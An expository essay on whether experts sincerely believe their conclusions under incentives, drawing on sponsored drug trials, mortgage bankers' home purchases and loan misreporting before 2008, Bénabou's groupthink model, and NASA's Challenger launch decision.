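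Prescribing records reveal little about whether doctors sincerely believe a promoted drug is better. A doctor who has come to believe this leaves the same record as one who thinks the alternatives are equally good and prescribes the promoted drug to please a salesperson she likes. The surveys and the prescribing data also cover different groups of doctors, so nobody can check whether the doctors who deny being influenced are the ones whose prescribing changes.

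### How a trial can favour its sponsor without false data

Doctors who ignore salespeople and read the research themselves still depend on trials that drug companies often pay for. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review of 75 papers, compared drug and device studies by source of funding. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as others to report results that favoured the sponsor's product, so if half of the other studies reported favourable results, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to draw favourable conclusions.

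Poor methods don't seem to explain this. The reviewers found no difference on most standard measures of quality, and sponsored studies did better on blinding (keeping patients and doctors from knowing who is getting which treatment).

A company has other ways to get a good result without making up data, even if, for example, its new antidepressant is only as good as the best existing one.

A company can make its drug look better by choosing a weak comparator (the treatment given to the other group of patients), because an average drug looks good next to a poor one. The economist Tamar Oostrom (2024) found in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* that companies do choose weaker drugs for comparison. The comparator may also explain part of the gap in *The Impact of Industry Funding on Randomized Controlled Trials of Biologic Therapies*, where 85% of industry-funded trials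 had a positive main result, against 67% of the rest. The gap was 14 points in trials that tested against another active treatment and 9 points in those that used a placebo or nothing. Neither of these smaller gaps was statistically significant, but only 37 trials had no declared industry funding, so the study could easily have missed a real difference.

A rival drug will seem weak if its dose is too low, and will seem to have bad side effects if its dose is too high.

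The company can also measure many outcomes and focus its paper on one that favors the new drug. If the two drugs are equally good, each outcome has about one chance in 40 of making the new drug look significantly better by luck. With ten independent outcomes, the chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.975¹⁰, or about 22%.

Finally, the company can choose which trials to publish. Suppose it runs ten fair trials, and by chance five favour the new drug and five favour the old one. If it publishes all five that favour the new drug and only one of the others, 83% of the published trials favour the new drug, even though every figure in them is accurate.

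### The same drugs under different sponsors

Companies may also sponsor trials of drugs that really are better, which would produce the Cochrane result without any bias. Oostrom ruled this out by comparing trials that tested the same pairs of antidepressants or antipsychotics but had different sponsors. Wyeth's Effexor came out ahead of Eli Lilly's Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials that Wyeth alone funded, but in only one of the three with other funding. Which drug works better doesn't depend on who pays for the trial, so a consistent difference across many such pairs must come from something the sponsors do.

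Across her whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its maker was involved in the trial. Its chance of being the best drug in the trial rose by 28 percentage points, from a base of 39%. She found no sign that sponsors had picked favourable doses, trial lengths or patients. When she added unpublished trials, she could attribute most of the effect to publication bias, because trials in which the maker's drug did well were more likely to be published.

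The effect was also smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance as a condition of publication. Other things changed in those years too, but a smaller effect is what one would expect if selective publication was the main cause, because registration makes it harder to hide a trial or change which outcome it reports.

The case against a funding bias still has defenders, though Oostrom's study weakened it. Roig-Loscertales (2026), in *Is there a funding bias in biomedical research?*, argues that nobody has identified a clear mechanism or shown convincingly that industry funding systematically distorts results, and that industry influence isn't a distinct form of bias. The last claim has some merit, since Oostrom traces most of the effect to publication bias, which researchers already knew about. But publication bias is itself a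 mechanism, and Oostrom's comparison of identical sets of drugs is fairly convincing evidence of distortion, at least in psychiatry.

Psychiatry may be unusual because patients' moods are hard to measure and the differences between drugs are small, so chance can easily affect the results. A study of cardiovascular trials, *Inadequate Reporting of Cointerventions, Other Methodological Factors, and Treatment Estimates*, found no association between industry involvement and the size of the reported benefit. However, the paper acknowledges that it may have missed an association because only 12% of its trials lacked industry funding.

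### What the sponsors knew

Oostrom's study is good evidence that sponsorship biases the published record, but not that anyone at the companies sincerely believed the biased record. Someone has to know about a trial to leave it unpublished, and some design choices are also clearly deliberate. Merck ran a trial of its painkiller Vioxx with the stated purpose of showing that it caused fewer stomach problems than the older drug naproxen. Oostrom notes that Merck's chief scientist described the trial as one of several "small marketing studies which are intellectually redundant". ProMarket, an online publication about economics, says that Merck also hid evidence that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attack and stroke. Internal tobacco industry documents show that executives knew for decades that smoking caused cancer and concealed it.

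Sincere error is still possible, because a failed trial usually has something wrong with it. Too many patients may have dropped out, or one hospital may have recruited people who weren't very ill. A company scientist who looks for such faults only when a trial fails applies asymmetric scrutiny, like the inspector who retested only the parts that failed. He could leave several trials unpublished and sincerely believe that the published ones give an accurate picture.

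The best hint of bias in interpretation comes from how researchers write up their results. Cochrane found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in others (a ratio of 0.83, from six papers). The choice of comparator or dose can affect the results, but it can't explain a conclusion that goes beyond them. The writer may have come to believe the conclusion or may have written it to please the sponsor, and the ratio doesn't show which.

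Investigators may also have personal ties to industry, for example as advisers or paid speakers. *Financial ties of principal investigators and randomized controlled trial outcomes* (2017), by Rosa Ahn and colleagues, examined 195 drug trials. The lead investigators had such ties in 76% of the trials with positive results and 49% of those with negative results. The association remained after the researchers accounted for who had funded the trial. But companies presumably like to hire investigators who work on promising drugs, and nobody has assigned consulting contracts at random, so this evidence has the same weakness as the studies of meals.

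### Careers and favourite theories

Researchers who take no industry money also have something to gain from their results. Mazar and Ariely, in *Dishonesty in scientific research* (2015), point out that journals, funders and promotion committees reward statistically significant findings and largely disregard the rest. A researcher who finds nothing after months of work therefore has a reason to keep looking. Researchers also become attached to their own models and may ignore data that don't fit. Mazar and Ariely think the temptation is greatest in preclinical research, such as work on animals and cells, where samples are often small and researchers don't have to declare in advance what they will measure. Their article is an opinion piece and doesn't measure how much career incentives bias research.

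Bias from academic career incentives is hard to measure. Researchers can compare trials with and without company money, but almost every scientist has a career, so there is no obvious comparison group. Oostrom left academic incentives out of her study partly because they are harder to assign to a particular drug. The sponsorship studies therefore measure the bias that industry money adds to whatever bias independent researchers already have.

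A 2012 survey gives some idea of what researchers do under this pressure. Leslie John, Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec asked more than 2,000 psychologists about questionable research practices, and offered some of them an incentive to answer truthfully. Among those offered the incentive, about two-thirds admitted to omitting some of the outcomes they had measured from a paper, while fewer than 2% admitted to falsifying data. Those who admitted to a practice generally thought it was defensible. This fits Kunda's account better than it fits widespread fraud. But a researcher can think it acceptable to drop an outcome without believing that his paper gives a full picture, so some of the psychologists may have been indifferent to whether theirs did.

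The best evidence on loyalty to a theory comes from trials of psychotherapy, where many investigators have invented or trained in one of the treatments they are testing. In 2013, Thomas Munder and colleagues combined earlier reviews and found that a therapy tended to do better in trials run by its supporters, with a correlation of about 0.26. Selection is a problem here too, since a researcher may support a therapy because it did well in his earlier trials. Supporters may also deliver the therapy better, in which case their patients really do recover more and the result is accurate.

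Mazar and Ariely suggest that scientists who develop a treatment shouldn't also test it. This would deal with attachment to a theory better than disclosure does, because a scientist who declares an interest still has it. American funding agencies rely on researchers' institutions to review disclosed interests, and those institutions may have interests of their own. In *What's It To Me?*, Bruton and Sacco asked over 200 people to judge invented conflicts of interest in academic research. Participants who thought they had a small personal stake in letting the research go ahead judged the conflicts more leniently.

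## Mortgage bankers who bought houses at the top of the market

Most of the experts described so far personally lost little or nothing when they were wrong, but some mortgage bankers invested a good deal of their own money in the market they worked in.

The bankers worked in securitization, the business of pooling thousands of mortgages and selling investors bonds that pay out as the borrowers repay. Banks earned fees on these bonds and paid large bonuses to the people who produced them. The safety of the bonds depended on house prices, because a borrower who is struggling to make payments can sell or refinance while prices are rising but may default once they fall. Across 20 large American metropolitan areas, prices doubled between 2000 and 2006 and then fell by more than 30%.

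Many people concluded after the crash that the bankers had known it was coming. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission reported to Congress that "alarm bells were clanging inside financial institutions".

### What a house purchase reveals

Bankers' public statements aren't enough to establish what they believed. In August 2007, Joseph Cassano of AIG Financial Products told investors he could hardly imagine a realistic scenario in which certain mortgage deals would lose a single dollar. He may have believed it, but he would have had good reason to say the same if he expected a disaster.

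*Wall Street and the Housing Bubble* (Cheng, Raina and Xiong, 2014) examines what people in the mortgage business did with their own homes. A manager who sells bonds that he expects to fail still collects his bonus, but if he buys a holiday house and its price falls, he loses his own money. His house purchases are therefore better evidence of what he believes about the market than his bond sales. Buying shares in his employer would reveal less, because he might do that out of loyalty.

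The researchers drew 400 managers from the attendance list of the industry's largest conference, held in Las Vegas in early 2006, and deliberately took extra names from firms at the centre of the crisis, such as Lehman Brothers and Countrywide. Most of the managers were vice presidents or managing directors, whose work included pricing the bonds. The researchers then used public records to trace the homes each manager bought and sold from 2000 to 2010.

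They did the same for 400 stock analysts who covered large companies other than homebuilders, and for 400 lawyers who didn't practise real-estate law. The analysts worked for similar firms and also earned more during the boom. The researchers matched the lawyers to the managers by age and place of work.

A manager who foresaw the crash should have sold property between 2004 and 2006. If he expected a crash but couldn't tell when, he should at least have avoided buying more. The researchers concentrated on second homes and moves to more expensive ones, because the timing of a first purchase often depends on things like having children. These are the numbers per 100 homeowners:

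| | Managers | Analysts | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold a home without replacing it, 2004 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 3.4 |
| 2005 | 2.4 | 4.4 | 6.0 |
| 2006 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 1.9 |
| Bought an extra or more expensive home, 2004 | 9.7 | 8.1 | 5.4 |
| 2005 | 12.1 | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| 2006 | 7.3 | 6.5 | 6.2 |

The managers showed no sign of getting out of the housing market, and they bought more homes than the analysts or the lawyers. After adjusting for age and for who already owned several homes, the researchers found that the gap with the analysts in 2005 was about seven purchases per 100 homeowners, which chance would rarely produce. The gap with the lawyers that year was about four and could be chance, and neither gap was significant in 2004 or 2006. These results are therefore better evidence that the managers weren't worried than that they were unusually optimistic. The managers had also bought significantly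 more than both groups in 2002, before what the researchers count as the bubble, so they may just have liked owning property.

To check whether some managers had bought on the way up and planned to sell at the peak, the researchers compared the return on each person's actual purchases and sales with what he would have earned by keeping the homes he owned at the start of 2000 and never trading. By the end of 2010, trading had lowered the managers' returns by 3.8 percentage points, and those of the analysts and lawyers by 2.0 points each. After adjusting for age, the managers did 2.7 points worse than the analysts, a statistically significant difference, and 1.8 points worse than the lawyers, which was not significant. The managers sold somewhat more homes than the others in 2007 and 2008, but this seems to have been mostly because they were losing their jobs.

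The managers may instead have foreseen the crash and bought anyway because they had suddenly become rich and wanted nicer houses. The average income of managers who bought homes rose from $246,000 in 2000–2003 to $339,000 in 2004–2006. But a manager who expected a crash should also have expected his bonuses to stop, and so should have bought a cheaper house relative to his income. The managers' average ratio of house price to income rose from 3.2 to 3.4, and the other groups' ratios rose too. The income figures come from mortgage applications and probably leave out some pay, so this check is rough.

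The managers also didn't leave more of the risk to their lenders. They typically borrowed about 80% of the price throughout the period, and they didn't favour states where a lender can't pursue a defaulter's other assets. The researchers couldn't see whether anyone had bet against housing through the stock market.

### People who expected the crash and still bought

Fortune's *Even housing bears bought big homes before the crash* raises an objection to treating the bankers' house purchases as evidence that they believed in the market. John Paulson, who bet hundreds of millions of dollars against housing, paid nearly $15 million for a Manhattan townhouse in 2004 and $12.8 million for a house in Southampton in 2006. Steve Eisman, who also bet on the crash, bought a Park Avenue apartment for nearly $7 million eight months before Lehman collapsed. He never lived in it and sold it for just over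 $5 million.

These cases show that one purchase reveals little about one person's beliefs. But Paulson was in a very different position from a vice president. A housing crash would cost him a few million on his houses and pay him far more on his bets, whereas a manager who spent three times his income on a house would have no gain to offset his loss unless he had secretly hedged. The objection would defeat the study if people who expected a crash generally bought as many homes as everyone else, but the purchases of a few very rich men aren't enough to establish that.

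The study also describes averages, so it could miss a few managers who foresaw the crash. If one in ten had done so and bought nothing, the group's purchases would have been only about a tenth lower, too small a difference to notice in a sample of this size. There probably were some such people. In their 2013 working paper, Cheng and colleagues mention a parody of "Ice Ice Baby" that a trader wrote in 2005, with a line about a looming housing bubble. The parody later became evidence in a lawsuit against Deutsche Bank.

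An April 2012 draft by Cheng and colleagues included a comparison that they left out of the published paper, between a smaller sample of 207 managers and 81 lawyers who did specialise in real estate. These lawyers knew the housing market but weren't trading in it. From 2004 to 2010 their housing returns, measured against never trading, were 2.6 percentage points better than the managers' and 2.3 points better than those of other lawyers. None of the roughly 23 real-estate lawyers who didn't own a home bought one in 2004 or 2005, whereas about six would have at the managers' rate.

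If this result is right, somebody who understood housing could be cautious in 2005, and the crash wasn't simply unforeseeable bad luck. It would also suggest that the managers' knowledge should have helped them but didn't, as one would expect if they had a reason not to use it. But the result depends on very few people, and its most striking part concerns first homes, which the researchers later treated as a poor guide to beliefs. The statistical evidence for the gap in returns was also weaker when they measured from an earlier year. And real-estate lawyers earn fees from a busy housing market too, so they shared some of the managers' incentive.

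### Optimism that pay may not have caused

The purchases are fairly good evidence that most of the managers sincerely expected no crash. But Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that their tests can't distinguish between the possible reasons for this belief.

The managers may have shared a widespread optimism. The analysts and the lawyers also lost money by trading, although neither group's pay depended on mortgage bonds. The 2012 draft cites the transcript of a Federal Reserve meeting in May 2006, at which the chairman, Ben Bernanke, called the cooling of the housing boom healthy and most officials expected a manageable slowdown. The gap between managers and analysts was also wider in southern California than in New York. Prices had risen faster in southern California, so people who merely expected the recent trend to continue would have been most optimistic there.

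Some of the optimism may have been an honest error built into the banks' models. According to the same draft, banks fitted their models to decades in which regional housing markets had moved largely independently, and missed that easy credit now linked them. Suppose each of two regions has a 5% chance of a crash. If the regions are independent, the chance that both crash is 0.25%. If the same credit boom drives both, that chance could be as high as 5%, so a bank using the old assumption could underestimate the risk by up to a factor of 20.

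Selection would produce the same data. Someone who expects house prices to collapse is unlikely to make a career in mortgage bonds, and in an article summarising their research, Cheng and colleagues suggest that some firms may even prefer optimists because they are cheaper to motivate. In that case, pay would have determined who held the job without changing anyone's beliefs.

The comparison within the industry comes closest to isolating the incentive. The 161 managers on the selling side did six percentage points worse with their own homes than the 239 on the buying side, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. This is what one would expect if people come to believe what they sell. But managers were not randomly assigned to the selling side, and optimists may have ended up there because they make better salesmen.

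Experiments provide better evidence that a stake can change beliefs about prices. In one by Guy Mayraz, which Bénabou describes in the paper discussed below, participants had to predict a future price and earned money for accuracy. Mayraz assigned some to be sellers, who would gain from a high price, and others to be buyers, and the two groups made systematically different predictions. Cheng and colleagues also cite a field experiment with bank loan officers by Cole, Kanz and Klapper as evidence that badly designed incentives can distort judgment. So pay plausibly contributed to the managers' optimism, but their house purchases add little evidence that it did.

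### False information about the loans

Other researchers have found that the same industry gave investors false information on a large scale, and that at least some of those responsible must have known it was false. One common falsehood was leaving out a second mortgage.

Suppose a family buys a $300,000 house with a first mortgage of $240,000 and a second of $60,000, and the bond's documents mention only the first. The investor thinks the family has $60,000 of its own money in the house. It actually has none, which makes it more likely to stop paying and abandon the house.

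In *Asset Quality Misrepresentation by Financial Intermediaries*, Piskorski, Seru and Witkin (2015) found false information about the borrower's stake in the home in 7–14% of loans. These loans defaulted 70% more often than similar loans with accurate information. The false information probably entered late in the chain between lender and investor, so dishonest borrowers can't fully explain it. It appeared in the securities of every reputable intermediary.

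*Who facilitated misreporting in securitized loans?* (Griffin and Maturana, 2016) used a wider definition of misreporting, which also covered inflated valuations and false claims that the borrower would live in the house. About 48% of loans showed at least one of these signs. In two-thirds of the cases with a hidden second mortgage, the same lender had issued both loans. The lender therefore had its own record of the second mortgage, which makes an honest error hard to believe, though whoever prepared the documents may not have checked.

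The valuations are harder to classify. *Collateral misreporting in the residential mortgage-backed security market* (Kruger and Maturana, 2021) found that 45% of appraisals for house purchases exactly matched the purchase price and almost none were below it. An appraiser can reasonably treat the agreed price as evidence of a house's value. But buyers sometimes overpay, and an appraiser who almost never finds an overpayment is either indifferent or searching for reasons to agree with the price. Lenders charged higher interest on loans with high appraisals, but bond prices hardly reflected those appraisals, so lenders seem to have noticed a risk that investors missed.

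These findings are consistent with the house purchases, partly because the people involved were not all the same. A manager pricing bonds needn't have seen any borrower's file. Someone could also lie about whether a particular loan had a hidden second mortgage while sincerely believing that house prices wouldn't fall nationwide.

The belief that prices would not fall makes the lie seem harmless. If prices rise by 10%, the family can sell for $330,000 and repay both mortgages, so the investor loses nothing by not knowing about the second. If prices fall by 30%, the house is worth $210,000, and a default would lose $30,000 on the first mortgage alone. A banker who thought such a fall impossible could therefore knowingly pass on a false document and still sincerely believe that the bond was sound. Bénabou reports findings by Foote, Gerardi and Willen that support this account. Banks kept many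 of the bonds themselves and lost heavily on them. Their analysts understood fairly well what would happen to the bonds if prices fell, but thought a fall very unlikely, even after prices had begun to drop.

The lies may also have made the managers more optimistic. *Did dubious mortgage origination practices distort house prices?* (Griffin and Maturana, 2016) reports that areas with many misreporting lenders had a 75% larger relative rise in house prices from 2003 to 2006 than other areas, and a 90% larger relative fall from 2007 to 2012. If misreporting got loans to people who would otherwise not have had them, it helped push up the prices that reassured the managers.

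It is less clear that the lies misled investors into causing the crisis. The Atlanta Fed's *Asset-Quality Misrepresentation as a Factor in the Financial Crisis* (2013) argues that the lies had little or no effect on what investors decided to buy. The link between the lies and pay is also uncertain. In the 2013 version of their paper, Piskorski and colleagues found that a firm's tendency to misreport was largely unrelated to its top managers' incentives. This suggests that executives' pay doesn't explain everything, though the bonuses of the people who handled the loans may have mattered more.

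### Bénabou's model of shared denial

So far the incentive has been a reward for reaching a conclusion. In *Groupthink*, Bénabou (2013) models a different motive. People enjoy looking forward to a good future and suffer while they wait for a bad one, so they are tempted to ignore warnings even when nobody pays them to.

In his model, colleagues work on a joint project and all see the same news about it. Each then decides whether to keep investing in it. Everyone's final payoff is

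payoff = value of the project × (*a* × own investment + (1 − *a*) × colleagues' average investment)

where investment is 1 for someone who invests and 0 for someone who doesn't, and *a* is how much a person's payoff depends on her own choice.

Suppose that *a* is one half, that the project is worth 4 if the news is good and −10 if it is bad, and that investing costs 1 in effort. A person's hope or dread beforehand matters to her as much as the payoff she expects. Now suppose the news is bad. Someone who accepts it stops investing, while someone who denies it believes the news is good, looks forward to a payoff of 4, and keeps investing.

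| | She faces the news | She denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Her colleagues face it | 0 | 4 − 1 − 5 = −2 |
| Her colleagues deny it | −5 − 5 = −10 | 4 − 1 − 10 = −7 |

If her colleagues are realistic, her payoff is 0 if she faces the news and −2 if she denies it. If they are in denial, their investments will lose her 5 whatever she does. Facing that loss adds 5 of dread while she waits, which brings her to −10, while denying it leaves her at −7. Denial therefore spreads once enough people have adopted it, even though everyone ends up at −7 when they could all have had 0.

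This happens because she can't escape the effects of what her colleagues do. If she could sell her shares and leave, facing the news would again do her no harm. It also depends on their denial hurting her. Suppose their misplaced enthusiasm is instead worth 1 to her, perhaps because they put in extra hours that benefit her. Facing the news then gives her 1 + 1 = 2, and denying it gives her 4 − 1 − 5 + 1 = −1. Denial now leaves her 3 worse off, compared with 2 among realists, so it doesn't spread.

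Bénabou argues that something similar can happen in markets where assets are hard to sell quickly, such as housing. Each person who keeps buying makes the eventual fall in prices deeper, which increases the loss that everyone else would have to admit on the assets they already own.

Bénabou cites the home-purchase study in support of his account of contagion, and one of its results fits. Managers at the firms whose shares did worst in the crisis also did 6.7 percentage points worse with their own homes than managers at the firms whose shares did best. Those at the worst-performing firms were going to be hurt most by their colleagues' mistakes. But a firm that happened to employ more optimists would probably have taken more risks and fallen further even without contagion. Bénabou noted that nobody had yet formally studied motivated thinking at the level of a whole firm or market.

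The model raises a doubt about a popular reform, which is to pay bankers in shares they can't sell for years, so that they suffer if their decisions turn out badly. Doubling the project's value in both states doubles everybody's stake. Among realists, this raises the penalty for denial from 2 to 3, which would make the bank more careful, as the reformers hope. But among deniers, it raises the advantage of denial from 3 to 7, which would make the bank's delusion harder to correct.

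In Bénabou's model, beliefs pass down the hierarchy because subordinates usually depend on their managers' decisions more than managers depend on theirs. A leader who ignores a warning makes it more painful for the staff to heed it. Bénabou thinks this applies well beyond banks, and one of his main examples is NASA.

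## NASA's estimates of shuttle risk before the Challenger accident

NASA lost the space shuttle Challenger and its crew of seven on 28 January 1986, when hot gas leaked through a joint in one of the two booster rockets. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had recommended waiting for warmer weather. Managers at Thiokol and NASA discussed this for more than two hours and decided to launch. The managers were competent and had nothing to gain from a disaster, but any of the inspector's four explanations, from honest error to lying, could in principle apply to them.

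Most of the evidence comes from the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission), which collected the documents and questioned the participants in 1986.

### Damage that the designers had not expected

Thiokol built each booster from steel segments and sealed each joint between them with two rubber rings, called O-rings, the second as a backup for the first. The designers didn't expect hot gas to reach either ring, and they expected pressure inside the rocket to close the joint, but a 1977 test showed that pressure opened it slightly. Engineers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the part of NASA in charge of the boosters, called the design unacceptable, but Thiokol thought it would work. In 1982 Marshall's managers accepted that the backup might not seal once the joint had opened, and reclassified the joint as one where a single failure could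 destroy the shuttle.

Inspectors examined the boosters that came back from each flight:

| Flight | What they found | How NASA responded |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a ring | Didn't mention it in the next flight's review |
| February 1984 | Erosion in two joints | Accepted Thiokol's calculation that erosion could reach 0.090 inches at most, and its test showing that a ring would seal with 0.095 inches gone |
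| January 1985, the coldest launch so far at 53°F (12°C) | Soot had got past the first ring in several joints | Called the risk acceptable |
| April 1985 | A ring in a nozzle joint had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and the backup was damaged | Required a fresh justification before each launch |

NASA accepted a margin of only about 5% in 1984. The damage in April 1985 was nearly twice the calculated maximum, but Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at Marshall, pointed out that the calculation assumed the ring would seal. He imposed a launch constraint, NASA's term for the requirement for a fresh justification, and then waived it for each of the next six flights.

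In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, a seal engineer at Thiokol, warned the company's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, that a similar failure between two segments could kill a crew. Thiokol set up a team to fix the joint, but one of its managers began an October progress report with the word "HELP!" In August, Thiokol and Marshall had told NASA headquarters that the lack of a good backup seal was a critical problem but that it was safe to keep flying.

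### The call on the eve of the launch

The forecast for the morning of the launch was 26°F. Boisjoly and his colleagues told Marshall's managers by telephone that cold stiffens rubber, so a ring might take too long to fill the gap as the joint opened. Lund recommended not launching if the rings were below 53°F. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, Mulloy objected that Thiokol was proposing a new launch rule on the eve of a launch, after 24 successful flights without one, and that NASA might have to wait until April to launch. George Hardy, a senior engineer at Marshall, said he was appalled by Thiokol's reasoning but wouldn't launch against the company's advice.

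Thiokol's staff asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly and another engineer, Arnold Thompson, argued against the launch until they decided that nobody was listening. Jerald Mason, the most senior manager present, then told Lund "to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers decided without the engineers, and Thiokol rejoined the call to recommend launching. Its main reasons were that a ring could survive three times the worst erosion seen so far and that the backup ring would seal if the first didn't. NASA had officially stopped counting on that backup in 1982. When a Marshall manager asked whether anybody disagreed, nobody spoke. Four senior officials, including the launch director, later testified that they hadn't known of Thiokol's objections.

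The flight records contained better evidence against launching than anything the engineers presented. People on the call compared the temperatures of only the flights that had damaged rings, and they saw no clear pattern because one of those launches had been at 75°F. They should have included the undamaged flights. The joints between segments were damaged on all four flights at 63°F or below, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, there would be only about a 1 in 300 chance that the four coldest flights would all be among the seven damaged ones.

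Some of this pattern could have come from a leak test. Thiokol had raised the test pressure shortly before the first cold flight, and the higher pressure blew more holes in the putty that shielded the rings. But among the 15 flights after that change, all four cold flights still had damage, compared with only two of the 11 warmer ones. The engineers who wanted to stop the launch hadn't made the comparison either, though it would have helped them, so this omission was probably an honest error.

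### From proving it safe to proving it unsafe

NASA normally expected a contractor to show that its equipment was ready to fly. Boisjoly testified that this time the engineers had to prove beyond doubt that it wasn't. Lund agreed, saying that he had always had to defend Thiokol's readiness to Marshall, but that evening he found himself looking for proof that the motor would fail and couldn't find any. He said he noticed the reversal only several days later.

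No engineer could have proved that the cold would make all six joints between the shuttle's booster segments fail, because only one of them did.

The next morning, another contractor, Rockwell, was worried that ice on the launch pad might hit the heat-protection tiles on the part of the shuttle that carried the crew, which Rockwell had built. NASA normally asked John Peller, Rockwell's vice president of engineering, to prove that a launch was safe, and he had told NASA that he couldn't. The Commission thought that Rockwell's advice was ambiguous, and found that the ice didn't cause the accident. But it also concluded that NASA seemed to be asking for proof of danger instead of proof of safety.

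Asymmetric scrutiny changes what people believe, whereas moving the burden of proof can reverse a decision without changing anyone's beliefs. Suppose everyone on the call privately put the chance of a fatal leak at 5%. The shuttle stays on the ground if Thiokol has to show that the chance is below 1%, but it flies if Thiokol has to show that a leak is likely.

The call probably involved some asymmetric scrutiny as well. Participants asked Boisjoly to quantify his concern, and he admitted he couldn't. In the Los Angeles Times' *NASA Procedures Flawed, Panel Says*, NASA officials say they hadn't accepted the engineers' advice because the data "didn't hold together". This was a reasonable criticism, but the case for launching had gaps too. Mulloy relied partly on two tests in which a ring had sealed at 30°F, neither of them in a real joint. When Thiokol changed its recommendation, Hardy asked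 for the new one in writing, but nobody is on record as asking Thiokol how likely the seal was to fail.

An uneven burden of proof can be reasonable. If losing a shuttle is a thousand times as bad as waiting for warmer weather, a cold launch makes sense only when the cold raises the chance of losing the shuttle by less than about one in a thousand, so doubt should favour waiting. NASA's usual rule was uneven for this reason. The reversal looks like motivated reasoning because it favoured the answer Marshall's managers wanted, and because nobody seems to have decided on it or, if Lund is right, even noticed it.

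### One in 100 or one in 100,000

In *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*, an appendix to the Commission's report, the physicist Richard Feynman compared estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a given flight. The estimates ranged from about 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. The managers' figure implied that NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

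Feynman, a member of the Commission, compared the figure with the record of earlier flights. Of nearly 2,900 flights by solid-fuel rockets, 121 had failed, about 1 in 25. Excluding the early failures of new designs might lower the rate to 1 in 50, and great care might lower it below 1 in 100, but he doubted that 1 in 1,000 was achievable. Each shuttle had two such rockets, which doubled the risk.

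NASA officials replied that these were unmanned rockets. In a 1985 safety analysis for missions carrying plutonium, the agency wrote that a manned vehicle's probability of success "is necessarily very close to 1.0". Feynman asked whether this meant the probability was close to 1 or ought to be. The same document said that NASA relied on engineering judgment instead of numerical probabilities. Feynman asked why, in that case, the managers' number differed so much from the engineers' judgment.

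The shuttle's run of safe flights couldn't justify the managers' estimate of 1 in 100,000 either. If the true risk was 1 in 100 per flight, there was still a 79% chance that all 24 flights before the Challenger accident would return safely. Someone who initially thought the two estimates equally likely should therefore have been only about 56% confident in the lower one after those flights. Feynman also argued that almost all flights would be perfect if the risk were 1 in 100,000, whereas the shuttle kept suffering damage that its designers hadn't intended.

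He also objected to the claim that the rings had a "safety factor of three", which was based on gas having eroded them only a third of the way to the depth at which a ring failed. If a beam in a new bridge cracks a third of the way through under its expected load, he wrote, the bridge has no safety factor at all. The formula for predicting erosion was unreliable. Some of the data points used to derive it were twice the predicted value, so erosion twice as deep as predicted wouldn't have been surprising.

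Engineers disagreed with each other, as well as with managers, about the chance that the shuttle's main engines would fail. Marshall's engineers put it at 1 in 300, while engineers at Rocketdyne, the company that made the engines, put it at 1 in 10,000. NASA's managers again said 1 in 100,000, and an independent consultant said 1 or 2 in 100. The manufacturer's engineers were much more optimistic than their customer's engineers, as one would expect if people come to believe in what they sell. But they also knew the engine best, which might explain their lower estimate, and there are too few estimates to tell which explanation is right.

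Feynman left open whether the managers believed their figure. He wrote that they might have been trying to reassure the government to protect NASA's funding, or might have been sincere and badly out of touch with their own engineers.

### Whether the managers knowingly accepted the risk

One reading of the accident is that managers knew the seal was dangerous and launched because they were behind schedule. NASA was under schedule pressure. According to the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, the agency planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990, but the nine it flew in 1985 had already strained the system. The Commission also concluded that Thiokol's managers reversed their recommendation to accommodate a major customer.

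*Power to Explore*, a history of Marshall, summarises the Commission's view that managers at Marshall and Thiokol "had known (or should have known)" that the joints were hazardous. A manager who knew was reckless, but one who only should have known may have sincerely believed the joints were safe.

The best evidence that managers knew the risk was serious would be a private note in which one who approved the launch admitted to expecting a serious chance of disaster. The Commission's account of the decision contains no such note, but it does contain warnings to managers. Boisjoly's memo was one. In another, Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, told Mulloy that he wouldn't want to explain the decision to a board of inquiry. These warnings show that some managers had heard about the danger, but not that they believed it was serious.

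The Commission found that Thiokol's managers and Marshall's project managers apparently didn't believe the erosion was critical, and that Marshall's managers thought there was ample margin. Their interests also count against the view that they knew the danger, since a disaster would harm them far more than a delay. NASA had also put a schoolteacher, Christa McAuliffe, on board, which would have been an extraordinary gamble for an agency that privately accepted a risk of 1 in 100.

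The clearest case of something like indifference is a memo that Thiokol's Brian Russell wrote in December 1985, proposing that NASA close the O-ring problem in its tracking system although nobody had fixed it. When the Commission asked him why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Mulloy testified that he had refused to close the problem, but the system listed it as closed five days before the launch. He called the listing a clerical error.

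### Vaughan and the normalization of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan argues that nobody at NASA knowingly broke the rules. Each time a shuttle returned safely with damaged seals, engineers and managers treated that amount of damage as normal and judged the next flight by it. She calls this the normalization of deviance. On her account, people can reach a disastrous decision through steps that each seemed reasonable and that their procedures allowed.

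If she is right, the documents should show people discussing the damage openly and justifying each step by the one before, and they largely do. The reviews described the erosion as within past experience, and Mulloy testified that NASA raised the limits for flying as it saw more damage. Even Boisjoly said he had been comfortable flying within the range of conditions already experienced. Feynman found the same drift in NASA's standards for the main engines. American aviation authorities counted a cracked turbine blade as a failure, but NASA came to count only a broken one, and by that definition no engine had failed.

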